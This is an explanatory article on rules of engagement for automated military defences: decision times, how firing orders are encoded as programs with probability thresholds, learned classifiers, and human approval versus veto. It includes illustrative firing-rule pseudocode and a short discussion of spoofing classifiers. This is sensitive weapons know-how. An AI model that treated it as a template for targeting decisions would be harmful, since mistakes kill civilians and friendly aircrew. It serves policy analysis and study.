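# Rules of engagement for military AI systems that act in milliseconds

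## Rules of engagement, automated weapons and the time there is to decide

Rules of engagement are orders from a competent authority that tell armed forces when, where, against whom and how they may use force. Governments wrote them for people, such as a ship's captain or a pilot. But some attacks are over before a crew could discuss them, and since about 1980 navies have carried guns that can detect an incoming missile and open fire by themselves. Vehicles and computer networks now have comparable defences. With such a system, somebody has to set a rule beforehand for when to fire, and the machine applies it during the attack. Armed forces are also adopting AI software that only proposes targets to commanders. The time each kind of system leaves for a human decision can largely be calculated, and it varies enormously.

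### What rules of engagement are, and what they are not

The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) quotes the official American definition of rules of engagement as directives that "delineate the circumstances and limitations" under which forces will start or continue combat. It stresses their value when a unit may be unable to reach higher authority. Militaries were therefore making such decisions in advance before they had automated weapons. A captain out of radio contact has always acted on instructions written earlier by someone who could only partly foresee the situation. The captain, though, can notice when the situation is not the one the writer had in mind.

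The law of war binds every force, whatever its orders. For instance, it forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause them excessive harm compared with the expected military advantage. Rules of engagement may never permit more than the law does, and they often permit less. Cole, Drew and colleagues (2009), in *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement*, a drafting guide for forces of any nation, note that some states accept less incidental harm to civilians than the law allows. A government may also put a target or weapon off limits for purely political reasons, such as to influence world opinion or to avoid provoking an opponent into a "self-defence" response.

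A commander's operation order assigns the mission, such as escorting tankers through a strait, while the rules of engagement determine whether the escort may fire on a speedboat that keeps approaching after a warning. Cole and colleagues also keep tactics, such as how the gunner should aim, out of the rules.

Drafters also have to decide whether a commander may take an action that the rules don't mention. The US standing rules, which date from 2005 and have been released with redactions (Department of Defense, 2023), are permissive. They allow a commander to use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a higher authority has restricted it or reserved the approval. The Sanremo drafters chose the opposite default, under which a commander has no authority to take an action the rules leave out, except in self-defence. The choice matters more when software applies the rules, because software refers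 unclear cases to headquarters only if someone has built in that step.

Rules of engagement only partly govern self-defence. Under the US standing rules, a unit commander always keeps the right and the obligation to defend the unit, whatever limits the mission places on force. Some other states let higher authority restrict a unit's self-defence, and some do not treat self-defence as a matter for rules of engagement at all. Even within US forces, the boundary between self-defence and other uses of force is unclear. *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2021) attributes part of this confusion to the standing rules themselves. It argues that their single test for targeting people by their conduct has led many soldiers to believe, wrongly, that self-defence is the legal basis for the force they use on deployment. The confusion matters for automated weapons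 because most weapons that react within seconds are defensive, and their authority to fire will usually rest on self-defence.

The US rules allow self-defence in response to either a hostile act or hostile intent. A *hostile act* is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property it has designated for protection. Force that directly impedes the forces' mission also counts. A missile flying towards a ship is a clear example. *Hostile intent* is the threat of imminent force, which an aircraft might show by turning towards the ship and locking a targeting radar on it. "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and whoever decides whether there is hostile intent must weigh all the facts known at the time. A sensor can detect most hostile acts, but identifying hostile intent requires inferring what other people are about to do.

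Neither finding is necessary once a competent authority has declared an opposing force hostile. Units may then attack its members on sight, unless they are surrendering or are too wounded or sick to fight. The *Operational Law Handbook* describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement from conduct to status.

### Systems that act and systems that advise

An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition comes from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) and is now used in general debate. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars, arguably meets it.

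Many autonomous weapons have a *human on the loop*, meaning that the system fires by itself unless a supervising person stops it. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that many warships carry as a last defence against missiles, can work this way. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot fire until a person approves that engagement, as when the crew of a Reaper drone releases each missile. The Pentagon's terms are "operator-supervised" and "semi-autonomous". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches these to "on the loop" and "in the loop" respectively, but only roughly. A semi-autonomous weapon may also attack a "specific target group" that an operator has picked, such as one formation of tanks, so a single approval can cover many shots.

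The same hardware can belong in either class. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission alone, supervised by an operator on the loop. Yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on every target. A weapon's class therefore depends partly on an order about how to use it, and such an order is much like a rule of engagement.

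A *decision-support system* is software that ranks, recommends or plans, and leaves the order to a person. The best-known example is Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. The main reason to distinguish these systems from autonomous weapons is that a decision-support system's mistake does harm only if a person fails to catch it, whereas an autonomous weapon's mistake is itself a shot at the wrong thing.

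A person who controls a weapon may still provide little protection. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, distinguishes control over a weapon from judgment about force. It gives the example of an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each recommended strike. Such an operator has full control but exercises little, if any, judgment. The paper also argues that automating basic tasks can give an operator more time to understand the wider situation.

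Newer software also makes it harder to distinguish systems that act from systems that advise. The company Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would "plan, test, and execute" multi-step actions, and Just Security finds it unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify this. A simple test still seems to work for most cases. However it is marketed, a system acts if force follows without anyone doing anything more, and advises if nothing happens until a person gives an order.

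### Distance divided by speed

The time available for a decision is roughly the distance to the threat divided by its speed. A rocket grenade fired at a vehicle from 50 m away and flying at 300 m/s arrives in 50 ÷ 300 = 0.17 seconds. A person needs at least about 0.2 seconds just to press a button when an expected light comes on, without considering what the light means. At 300 m the crew would have one second, still too little to recognise the threat, weigh it and choose a response.

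A sea-skimming missile gives a ship longer, though the curve of the Earth takes most of the warning away. A radar cannot see a low missile until the missile comes over the horizon. From a height of *h* metres the radar horizon lies about 4.12 × √*h* kilometres off. (The constant is the square root of twice the Earth's radius, in suitable units, with the radius enlarged by a third because air bends radar waves slightly downwards.) The horizon distances of the radar and of the missile add up. For a radar 20 m above the water and a missile flying at 5 m:

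4.12 × (√20 + √5) = 4.12 × 6.71 ≈ 28 km

At 850 m/s, about two and a half times the speed of sound, the missile covers that distance in about 32 seconds. A slower missile, at 300 m/s, would take 92 seconds. A higher radar would also give the ship more time. A radar on an aircraft at 1,000 m would detect the fast missile at about 140 km, leaving the ship more than two and a half minutes.

The crew has only part of the 32 seconds to decide. Suppose the ship wants to stop the missile 8 km out, with an interceptor that also flies at 850 m/s. The missile reaches that point after 23 seconds and the interceptor takes 9 seconds to get there, so about 14 seconds remain for detecting the missile, tracking it, deciding and launching. A practised officer can approve a shot in that time but can't consult anyone off the ship. If the interceptor misses, a gun that can hit only within the last 2 km has 2.4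 seconds to stop the missile.

At the far end of the scale, an intercontinental missile covering 10,000 km at an average of 5.5 km/s takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A policy of launch on warning, which means firing back before any warhead has landed, has to be carried out within that time.

Shorter times also change what the rules can require. Under the US standing rules, forces should warn an opponent and give it a chance to withdraw "when time and circumstances permit". A patrol boat facing a slow vessel can do that. An incoming rocket grenade can't be warned off, so the fastest defences have to omit this step and base the decision to fire entirely on the finding of a hostile act.

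### Where the systems fall

The cases below use round numbers to show the scale. Real ranges and speeds vary with the weapon and the terrain.

| System | Illustrative case | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic warfare | Jamming a radio that changes frequency 100 times a second | 0.01 seconds per frequency |
| Vehicle protection | Rocket grenade from 50 m | 0.17 seconds |
| Ship gun | Last 2 km of a fast missile's flight | 2.4 seconds |
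| Network defence | Self-spreading malicious code | Seconds or less |
| Network defence | Intruder exploring a network by hand | Hours to days |
| Defence against a drone group | 20 drones seen at 3 km, flying at 30 m/s | 100 seconds, or 5 per drone |
| Targeting software | Missile launcher about to move | Minutes |
| Targeting software | Fixed building | Usually days |

Vehicle protection systems such as Israel's Trophy, which shoots down rockets and missiles just before they strike, are the clearest case for full automation. Ship guns that fire in the last seconds before impact come close. American officials said in 2018 that the Phalanx gun, the Aegis ship-defence system and the Patriot air-defence missile have autonomous functions because a machine can hit incoming projectiles much faster and more accurately than a gunner working by hand.

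Distance hardly affects the pace of electronic warfare. A radio signal crosses 30 km in a ten-thousandth of a second, so the pace depends on how often the opponent changes the signal. People cannot choose each response, but they can decide which bands the jammer may jam and when it may transmit.

Decisions in network defence range from those that must be automatic to those that can wait for a person, and talk of war "at machine speed" tends to blur the difference. In its first minute, the Slammer worm of 2003 doubled the number of computers it had infected about every 8.5 seconds. Only an automatic block can keep up with that. But speed is a much weaker argument for automatically striking back at a computer in another country than for blocking traffic or cutting off one's own infected machine, because a counterstrike can generally wait for a person once the block holds. Margulies (2020),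 in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, treats the legal problem as one of balancing proportionality against the need for speed. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyberspace capabilities.

With drones, the difficulty is often that many arrive at once. A hundred seconds is ample time for a lone operator to deal with one drone, but it allows only five seconds each for twenty drones and two seconds each for fifty. A second operator or a better display would help with drones, but not with a rocket-propelled grenade.

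Drone groups on the attack seldom need to choose a target in milliseconds. Armies automate them because the radio link can be lost. Ukrainian intelligence described Russia's V2U drone, in use since February 2025, as able to choose and attack targets where jamming has cut off any operator. Losing the link is a serious military reason to automate, but a commander can deal with it in other ways, such as ordering a drone that loses contact to break off. The longer such a weapon flies alone, the more out of date its orders become. Just Security gives the example of a swarm sent against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is uncertain whether the original approval still covers hunting them one by one.

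The people who buy and use targeting software usually set the pace of decisions, since the target seldom requires haste. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes one such product and continuing worries about how to govern software agents. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relied on Bloomberg's account of internal documents. By September witnesses were telling Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A headquarters that receives options within seconds can still take longer to choose among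 them. If it decides at the speed of the software, it has chosen to shorten its own time to decide, unless the target is about to move.

The fastest layers of defence cannot work if a person has to approve each action. For a vehicle protection system or a last-ditch ship gun, someone has to decide before the first shot what counts as an incoming threat, in which directions the system may fire, and who may switch it on. The same holds for jamming and automatic network blocks. The case for automation is already open to dispute when there are 14 seconds to decide, and with several minutes it rests on the numbers involved, broken communications links or a wish to act faster than the enemy. Those may be good reasons in a given war, but a commander who automates because of them is making a choice, and could have kept a person in the decision at some military disadvantage.

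## Writing a rule of engagement so that a machine can apply it

Suppose a warship about to pass a hostile coast receives an order made up of ordinary parts: until 18:00, fire without further permission on any missile that approaches from the north and threatens to hit the ship. A gunnery officer would understand this immediately, but a computer could not apply it as written, because no sensor directly detects "a missile" or "a threat". A radar detects that something at a certain distance and bearing reflected its signal, and a few seconds later that something closer did too. Somebody therefore has to replace each term in the order with a measurement and a number. Each number will include some objects the order's author never had in mind and exclude others the author would have wanted to stop.

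### Orders that are nearly code already

Air defenders have long worked under short standing orders that a machine could apply almost unchanged. The best known is the *weapons control status*. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a formal order. Crews may therefore fire at an unidentified aircraft under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight", even if the aircraft behaves the same way. The U.S. Army's air-defence manual (2020) lists the status as one of six categories of rules of engagement. The others are self-defence, the criteria for identifying aircraft, direct fire orders, and two categories that set how and at what level commanders control the shooting.

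On some US warships, officers fill in what the navy calls a doctrine statement. It is in effect a form, and a computer compares every object it is tracking with the entries. Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey (2001), in *Integrated Ship Defense*, describe the version in the Ship Self-Defense System, which links the radars, missiles, decoys and Phalanx guns of amphibious ships and, in a later version, aircraft carriers. They put a typical manual decision at 15 seconds, when a supersonic sea-skimming missile may leave only 20. The example they published looks like this, with the abbreviations spelled out:

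| Entry | Short-range missile | Phalanx gun | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | Air | Air | Air |
| Identity threshold | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Source of the track | Radar | Radar | Any |
| Invalid results from a coded radio query | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum speed | 500 knots | 500 knots | Left open |
| Height, and closest approach to the ship | Left open | Left open | Left open |
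| Response | Normal | Sensitive | Normal |
| Automation | Automatic | Automatic | Semi-automatic |
| Missiles authorised | 2 | – | – |

The identity entry only requires an object to be "unknown" for the ship to fire at it automatically, so the example comes close to weapons free for anything faster than 500 knots. "Sensitive" means that the system may act on weaker evidence than "Normal" requires. Officers can assign different statements to different sectors around the ship, which is how they enter a condition such as "from the north" into the software.

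### From radar echoes to a named object

Successive radar positions give an object's speed and course, from which the computer can work out how close it will pass to the ship. Height helps to separate a sea-skimming missile from an airliner, though some naval radars estimate it only roughly. Emissions can be very strong evidence, since a missile that homes by radar can be identified by its signal when it switches the radar on. An object is also much more suspicious if it first appears beside a coastal missile battery, or separates from an aircraft, than if it has followed an air route for an hour.

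To identify an aircraft by radio, the ship sends a coded query, and a friendly military aircraft's transponder answers with the right code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is only weak evidence that it is hostile. Civil aircraft don't carry military codes, and a friendly aircraft's equipment can fail or the signal can fade.

Before applying a rule of engagement, the system has to judge whether a radar track is a real object. Waves and coastlines produce false echoes, and some weather bends radar signals so that returns from hundreds of miles away seem to come from nearby. The Ship Self-Defense System gives each track a quality score, which is the base-10 logarithm of the average number of hours between false tracks of that kind. If a radar produces one such false track every 24 hours, the score starts at log 24 = 1.38, and each further point means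 that false tracks are ten times rarer.

The score rises with each new detection and falls with each missed one. How far it rises depends on how likely it is that a stray echo merely happened to land in the right place. Thomas, Bailey and colleagues (2001), in *SSDS Mk 2 Combat System Integration*, give this probability as

1 − (1 − A/G)ᴺ

where A is the size of the window in which the computer expects the next echo, G is the size of the whole region, and N is the number of echoes in the region on each sweep. If the window takes up a thousandth of the region, ten echoes give a 1% chance of a false match and 200 echoes give 18%. A track over a cluttered coast therefore takes longer to earn permission to fire than one over open sea. To save time, the system can point a more precise fire-control radar at a doubtful track.

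A high score shows only that an object is present, and an airliner can score as high as a missile, so identifying the object requires separate criteria. The U.S. Army manual distinguishes positive identification, which relies on an object's observed characteristics or its radio reply, from procedural identification, which relies on whether it keeps to agreed routes, heights and times. The manual's examples of hostile criteria are loose. Crews may declare an aircraft hostile if it begins an attack, "appears" to be in an attack posture, or gives no proper friendly code. For ballistic missiles, the manual recommends identifying them by trajectory, which almost nothing else shares.

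In a scenario in Whitely (2001), *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*, an aircraft leaves a dense stream of airliners, and its label changes from "unknown, assumed friendly" to "unknown, assumed hostile" based only on this departure from routine. The label becomes "positive hostile" after a hostile act, when missiles separate from the aircraft.

### The order as a program

With those inputs, the invented order might become the following. The numbers are illustrative.

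```
RULE northern_missiles
  approved by:  commanding officer
  valid:        06:00 to 18:00, ship in patrol area, not revoked
  limit:        6 missiles in total

FOR EACH track, at every update:

  IF rule not valid OR limit reached -> alert officer, hold fire
  IF correct friendly reply          -> hold fire

  identity_ok =
    status FREE:   identity is not "friendly"
    status TIGHT:  identity is "hostile"
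    status HOLD:   identity is "hostile" AND attacking this ship

  IF  identity_ok
  AND track quality >= required level
  AND bearing between 315 and 045 degrees
  AND speed  >= 500 knots
  AND height <= 1,000 feet
  AND closest approach <= 1,000 yards
  AND 3 coded queries unanswered, or no time left to ask
  AND P(threat) > F / (F + M)
  AND no friendly or civilian track in the line of fire
      -> fire 2 missiles, check the result, start again

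  ELSE -> alert officer if the track is closing, hold fire
```

All the conditions in the long list must hold at once, so each added condition makes the rule narrower. In cases the order does not otherwise cover, the last line makes the machine hold fire and call a person. This matches the Sanremo handbook's default that anything the rules leave out is forbidden. If a programmer wrote "fire" in that line instead, it would reverse the policy of the whole order.

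The line for weapons hold also depends on an easily missed decision about whether the machine may still fire in self-defence. Hold permits self-defence, and an automatic shot at an incoming missile surely counts. But a commander who orders "hold" may expect the machine to stop firing altogether. The meaning of the order should be settled before the ship sails, and the program has to record it.

Permission ends at 18:00, or earlier if the ship leaves its patrol area, uses up its missiles or receives a revocation. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons similarly requires a system to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator. The right of self-defence does not lapse at 18:00, so the expiry should return the decision to the crew and leave them able to fire. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues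 (2026) propose a more general version for AI agents, in which software evaluates a legal instrument each time an agent acts, under the law then in force, and ties the agent to an identified legal person. The "approved by" line in the rule above is a crude form of that tie.

### Automatic, semi-automatic and what lies between

A machine can apply the same rule with or without a person approving each action. According to a US Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, crews can use the Ship Self-Defense System as a decision aid that displays a recommendation to engage, or as an automatic weapon that fires, jams or launches decoys. In Whitely's scenario, the officers enter their settings earlier in the evening. When the attack comes, they approve the first shots in semi-automatic mode and let the machine fire the last ones on its own.

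Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has two such settings. Engagement can be automatic or semi-automatic, and identification can be automatic or manual. A crew can therefore insist on approving every shot while leaving the computer to decide what each object is. Their approval then adds little protection unless they can check the computer's identification independently. The stakes also depend on the target. CSIS's *Patriot* page lists ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, loitering munitions and aircraft among the targets the system can engage, and only aircraft can have a crew on board.

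The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) page describes Aegis as a total weapon system, "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Published accounts use different names for its modes but describe a similar range, from the crew ordering each launch to the ship firing at any track that matches its doctrine statements unless someone intervenes. The Phalanx gun needs less information than Aegis does in any of these modes. When operating alone, it judges an object by its movement, chiefly whether it is closing at a suitable speed and could still hit the ship. It does not check for a friendly identification code, which would be reckless in a weapon with a range of a hundred kilometres but is tolerable here because the gun reaches only a couple.

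### How sure is sure enough?

One line of the program compares a probability with F/(F + M). F is the cost of hitting a harmless object, M is the cost of letting a threat through, and p is the probability that the object is a threat. If the ship fires, it pays F only when the object is harmless, so the expected cost of firing is (1 − p)F. If it holds fire, it pays M only when the object is a threat, so the expected cost of waiting is pM. Firing is the better choice when

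(1 − p)F < pM

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), and therefore

p > F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of F to M. If hitting a harmless object is ten times as bad as letting a threat through, F = 10M and the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If letting a threat through is ten times as bad, the ship should fire even when the probability that the object is a threat is only about 0.09.

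Expressing the threshold as odds makes it easier to connect with evidence. A probability of 10/11 that the object is a threat means odds of ten to one. By Bayes' rule, those odds equal the odds before anyone looked at the track, multiplied by how much more likely the sensor readings are from a threat than from a harmless object. Suppose that in wartime one track in eleven is a threat, so the starting odds are 1 to 10. To reach the threshold, the readings then have to be 100 times more likely from a threat. In a tense peace the starting odds might be 1 to 100,000, and the readings would have to be a million times more likely. The same radar data can therefore justify firing in wartime but not in peacetime. The army's colour codes for air-defence warnings (white when an attack is improbable, yellow when it is probable, red when it is imminent or under way) give crews this kind of starting estimate,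 so a commander who changes the code from white to red is in effect telling them to fire on weaker evidence.

The simple formula assumes that each shot works and that a threat not fired on now will certainly get through. A ship with several layers of defence can set a higher threshold for its first interceptor. If a gun would still stop the missile with probability 0.8, the expected loss from holding back the interceptor is only 0.2M. With F = 10M, the interceptor's threshold rises to 10/10.2, or 0.98. This ignores the chance that the gun, too, fires at something harmless. The published doctrine statement follows the same pattern, with the defensive missile on "Normal" and the last-ditch gun on "Sensitive".

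As far as public descriptions show, real systems use tolerated error rates instead of an explicit F and M, and these rates serve much the same purpose. Prengaman and colleagues say that the acceptability of a mistaken action falls in proportion to the damage it could do, and they list rates on that basis. A false alert to the operators may occur once in 24 hours, a false recommendation to fire once in *x* hours, a false automatic burst from the gun once in 10*x* hours, and a false automatic missile launch once in 100*x* hours. The value of *x* is classified. Thomas and colleagues add that the required average interval between false engagements is much longer than the system's expected lifetime. This is less reassuring for a fleet than for one ship. If the interval were 1,000 years per ship, a hundred ships running continuously in automatic mode would average one false engagement every ten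 years.

These figures also come mainly from the control of false tracks, so they mostly measure how often the ship would shoot at nothing. They are much less useful for estimating how often it would shoot at a real aircraft that posed no threat. The second error is the one that kills people, and its frequency depends on traffic, identification equipment and the behaviour of pilots, none of which a radar engineer controls.

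Several people seem to share the choice. Engineers at a university laboratory defined the actions and their tolerated rates, which the navy's ship-defence community then generally accepted. Somebody approves the thresholds ahead of time, and the ship's officers then pick "Normal" or "Sensitive". Leaving that last choice entirely to the officers is a problem because M falls on the crew, while F falls mostly on other people, such as airline passengers, another ship's aircrew or a government suddenly facing an international crisis. Even a conscientious captain is badly placed to weigh the two. It would make more sense for political authorities to set a minimum ratio of F to M for each theatre, and to let captains demand more certainty than that ratio requires but never less.

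### Four approaching objects

The cases below show what the program would do. In each one, the status is weapons free and the object comes from the north.

A missile skimming the sea straight at the ship at 850 metres per second, about 1,650 knots, meets every physical condition and answers no query. Very few harmless things fly like that, so it easily passes the probability test, even in peacetime, and the program fires. But a missile that climbs and then dives on the ship would exceed the 1,000-foot height limit, and the program would only raise an alarm. Such missiles are a recognised threat, and the navy's engineers built special methods to track them. Raising the limit for all objects would let airliners meet the height condition, so the better repair is a second rule for objects in a steep, fast dive.

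An airliner that strays from its route at 35,000 feet and 470 knots falls well outside both the speed and the height conditions for firing, so the program holds fire. The margin is thin in the published example, which leaves the height entry open, because a 60-knot tailwind would raise the airliner's ground speed to 530 knots. The airliner can't answer a military code, so its protection would have to come from another entry that the officers filled in or from the system's separate evaluation of threats. Leaving the route should count for little as evidence of a threat, because pilots also do it to avoid thunderstorms. People also mistake airliners for threats without an automatic mode, as the crew of USS Vincennes did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

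The order itself is hard to write for a slow drone. If a drone is circling 4 kilometres away at 60 knots, the program correctly leaves it to an officer because it is not a missile. The drone may only be watching, but the U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) noted that drones also mark targets with lasers, act as decoys and provoke defenders into switching on their radars. The army's 2020 manual accordingly allows forces to declare a drone hostile solely for conducting surveillance. A programmer could write that rule as "circles within 5 kilometres for three minutes", but a journalist's drone would also fit that description.

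The threshold also gives an uncomfortable result for the drone. No one is on board, so F looks small. If it were a tenth of M, the ship should fire at a probability of 9%. That result is only as reliable as the estimate of F, which has to include the political damage from destroying another state's aircraft in peacetime. A drone at 60 knots leaves more than two minutes to decide, even if it turns towards the ship, so the decision doesn't have to rest on a formula.

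The hardest case is a damaged friendly fighter returning low, fast and straight towards the ship with a dead transponder. If it is still flying at 500 knots, it can meet every listed condition except the probability test. Thomas and colleagues describe a safeguard in which the system, where time allows, sends at least three queries to an object before engaging it, spaced so that they do not all fall in the same period of poor reception. This works well against fading signals. If a working transponder misses one query in ten, it will miss three independent queries only once in a thousand.

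But a broken transponder misses all of them. If 1% of returning friends have one, the chance that a friend stays silent three times is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

which is eleven times the naive figure, and a hundred more queries would scarcely reduce it. A program that treated every silence as fresh evidence would talk itself into firing. The remedy is a different kind of information, such as a reserved corridor and speed for aircraft that cannot answer. That is procedural identification again, and it works only if the damaged aircraft can still reach the corridor. Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and later software brought better identification, including the newer Mode 5 radio codes, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office.

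### Whether anyone can judge intent in advance

Critics of such rules argue that the legal tests cannot be reduced to a fixed set of inputs. Judging hostile intent requires considering all the known facts, and sensors miss many of them. For example, a ceasefire may have begun that morning, or a pilot may be reporting an emergency in broken English on a civil frequency. Proportionality, the ban on civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, is even harder to encode because the two have no common unit and the advantage changes during the battle. Bell (2025), in *Navigating the Minefield*, adds that the principles behind these tests were meant for human moral agents, so applying them directly to algorithms is problematic.

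This objection also applies to the formula with F and M, which appears to calculate proportionality. Someone had to judge proportionality to produce the numbers, and the arithmetic doesn't improve that judgment.

Defenders of automated rules can accept almost all of this, but reply that the machine need not judge intent if a person has already done so for a narrow class of target, a place and a time. An officer who approves the missile rule at 06:00 has concluded that anything low, fast and on a collision course in that sector during those hours is an attack, and that the wreckage would fall into empty sea. The program only checks whether a case is one the officer meant to cover. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) recommends restricting the type of target, the area and the duration in this way, using the weapon where no civilians are present, and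 keeping a person able to intervene. The Pentagon's directive reflects similar reasoning. It exempts supervised defences against *materiel* targets (objects, as opposed to people) from its special senior review if those defences protect crewed platforms or occupied bases from attacks that are sudden or come in overwhelming numbers.

How strong this reply is depends on how one reads the law of war. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) describes two readings. On the first, the law regulates effects, and any combination of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. The test is then whether the rule makes fewer mistakes than a crew would in the same 20 seconds. On the second, the law also requires human beings to make certain evaluations, so a low error rate is not enough. It then matters whether an evaluation made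 at 06:00 for a whole class of objects counts as an evaluation of the one that arrives at 14:37. The paper finds that existing law gives no general answer on how much human involvement it requires, and asks states to settle, among other things, how far ahead a person may make such an evaluation.

The case for judging beforehand is strong for missiles at sea on either reading. The class of target is distinctive, the assumptions hold for hours, and a person who looked at the track at the last moment would have little to add. The case weakens when any of these conditions no longer holds. An officer who approves a weapon to search for "armoured vehicles" near a town has to predict where the civilians will be, and a prediction that was sound at dawn may be wrong once the buses start running. The program can check some assumptions, for example by suspending itself when a fishing boat enters the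 sector, but only if someone thought to write them down.

A narrow rule may also be loosened over time. Bell's main historical case is the submarine. Before 1914 the accepted practice was to stop a merchant ship and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. Germany abandoned this in the waters around Britain in February 1915, and the United States, which had supported restoring the rule between the wars, did the same against Japan in the Second World War. A limit on speed or bearing is much easier to relax than a naval custom, because one officer can change it at a keyboard. The argument from prior judgement therefore needs a second rule about who may change the limits. Bell's own proposal, which allows autonomous responses without communications only under strict pre-programmed conditions, needs one just as much.

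### Fixed criteria and learned classifiers

Every part of the program above except P(threat) is a criterion that somebody chose and can read. Engineers could estimate that probability from tables of known aircraft and missiles or, increasingly, with a *learned classifier*, a program that derives its own criteria from thousands of labelled examples. A classifier may recognise a missile from subtle features of its radar echo that no one would have thought to specify, and it may well be more accurate on average, but it has to be tested very differently.

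A tester can try a fixed speed limit at 499 and 501 knots and be confident about everything on either side. If the system later fires wrongly, an investigator can find which condition failed to exclude the object. A learned classifier has no such written boundary, so testers have to sample its behaviour. To show with 95% confidence that it mistakes fewer than one harmless object in 10,000 for a threat, they need about 30,000 independent trials without a single error. The trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the weapon will operate. This is hard to arrange even for conventional systems. In 2017 the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, was still recommending that the army test Patriot during exercises with large numbers of different aircraft types. The Ship Self-Defense System's engineers partly addressed the problem by running the automatic mode for long periods with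 no weapon connected and counting how often it would have acted wrongly. This method measures errors in ordinary traffic well, but it provides much less information about how an enemy would behave on the first day of a war.

A classifier's score may also differ from the probability that the firing rule requires. Suppose a classifier flags 99% of threats and 1% of harmless objects, and its designers trained it on equal numbers of each. In that training set, a flagged object has a 99% chance of being a threat. At sea, with one threat for every thousand harmless objects, the odds that a flagged object is a threat are 99 to 1,000, or a 9% chance. A program that compared the original 0.99 with the threshold of 0.91 would fire, and would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Designers can correct for this, but only if someone supplies a realistic initial estimate of how common threats are and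 revises it as the situation changes.

Deceiving a fixed threshold is different from deceiving a learned classifier. An enemy who learns that the minimum speed is 500 knots can fly at 490. Designers can best protect against this by choosing criteria that are hard to fake without weakening the attack. A missile that slows down gives the ship more time, and one that stays off a collision course for longer has a harder turn to make at the end. With a learned classifier, neither side may know which features matter, and an enemy who can experiment on a captured copy may find a coating or a flight path that changes the label with almost no loss of performance. The Pentagon's directive requires AI in weapons to withstand such spoofing and to be tested against opponents who adapt. For weapons that need senior review, it also requires a new review when changes to the algorithms or the intended targets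 go substantially beyond what officials approved. That requirement would be somewhat hard to apply to a classifier that engineers retrain every few weeks.

A cautious design would let the classifier block a shot but never authorize one. The system would fire only if all the fixed criteria held and the object did not look to the classifier like an airliner or a friendly aircraft. This protects harmless aircraft, because a classifier that mistook one for a missile could not cause a shot by itself. It also gives an attacker a reason to make missiles look like airliners, which somewhat raises the chance that a real missile gets through. That added risk may be too high for a last-ditch gun with two seconds left, but it is probably acceptable for a long-range missile battery beside a busy air route.

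## What human supervisors can do when the machine is faster

Once the system is running, a firing rule may require people to approve each shot, give them a short time to veto it, or have them approve a whole mission or area and then wait. These arrangements differ most in what happens when the person does nothing, which is common in a fast attack because there may be no time to act.

### What happens if nobody acts

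| | Approval of each shot | Veto within a time window | Approval of a mission or area |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | An object on the screen, the computer's label for it, and anything else the crew can check | The same | Maps, intelligence and forecasts beforehand, perhaps nothing afterwards |
| Time to decide | Until the last useful moment to fire | Until the system fires | Hours or days before the start, then only as long as the radio link lasts |
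| If the person does nothing | No shot | The system fires | The system carries on until it reaches a limit |
| Likely result of overload | A real threat gets through | The system hits something harmless | The system acts on outdated assumptions |

A supervisor has to notice an alert, understand it and act on it, and understanding takes the most time. The fast sea-skimming missile described earlier left a ship about 14 seconds for everything from detection to launch. Suppose detection and tracking take four seconds, and the officer then needs two to notice the alert, six to compare the computer's label with the object's height and radio reply, and one to press the button. The total is 13 seconds, so the officer has time for one missile but can't properly examine a second that arrives with it. Practice shortens each step, but a hurried officer is most likely to skip the comparison, which is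 the only reason to have an officer there.

A larger attack shows how much the default matters. Suppose the software proposes 100 shots, ten of them at friendly aircraft. The crew has time to examine half the proposals, including five of the mistakes, and judges them all correctly. If each shot needs approval, the system doesn't fire the unexamined half, so it hits no friendly aircraft but leaves 45 real threats unanswered. If the crew has only a veto, the unexamined shots go ahead, so the system engages all 90 threats but also fires at five friendly aircraft. Choosing between these settings again means weighing how bad it is to hit something harmless against how bad it is to let a threat through.

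If a crew approves proposals without examining them, requiring its approval has the same result as giving it a veto. The crew fires at the same five friendly aircraft, although on paper a person authorised every shot.

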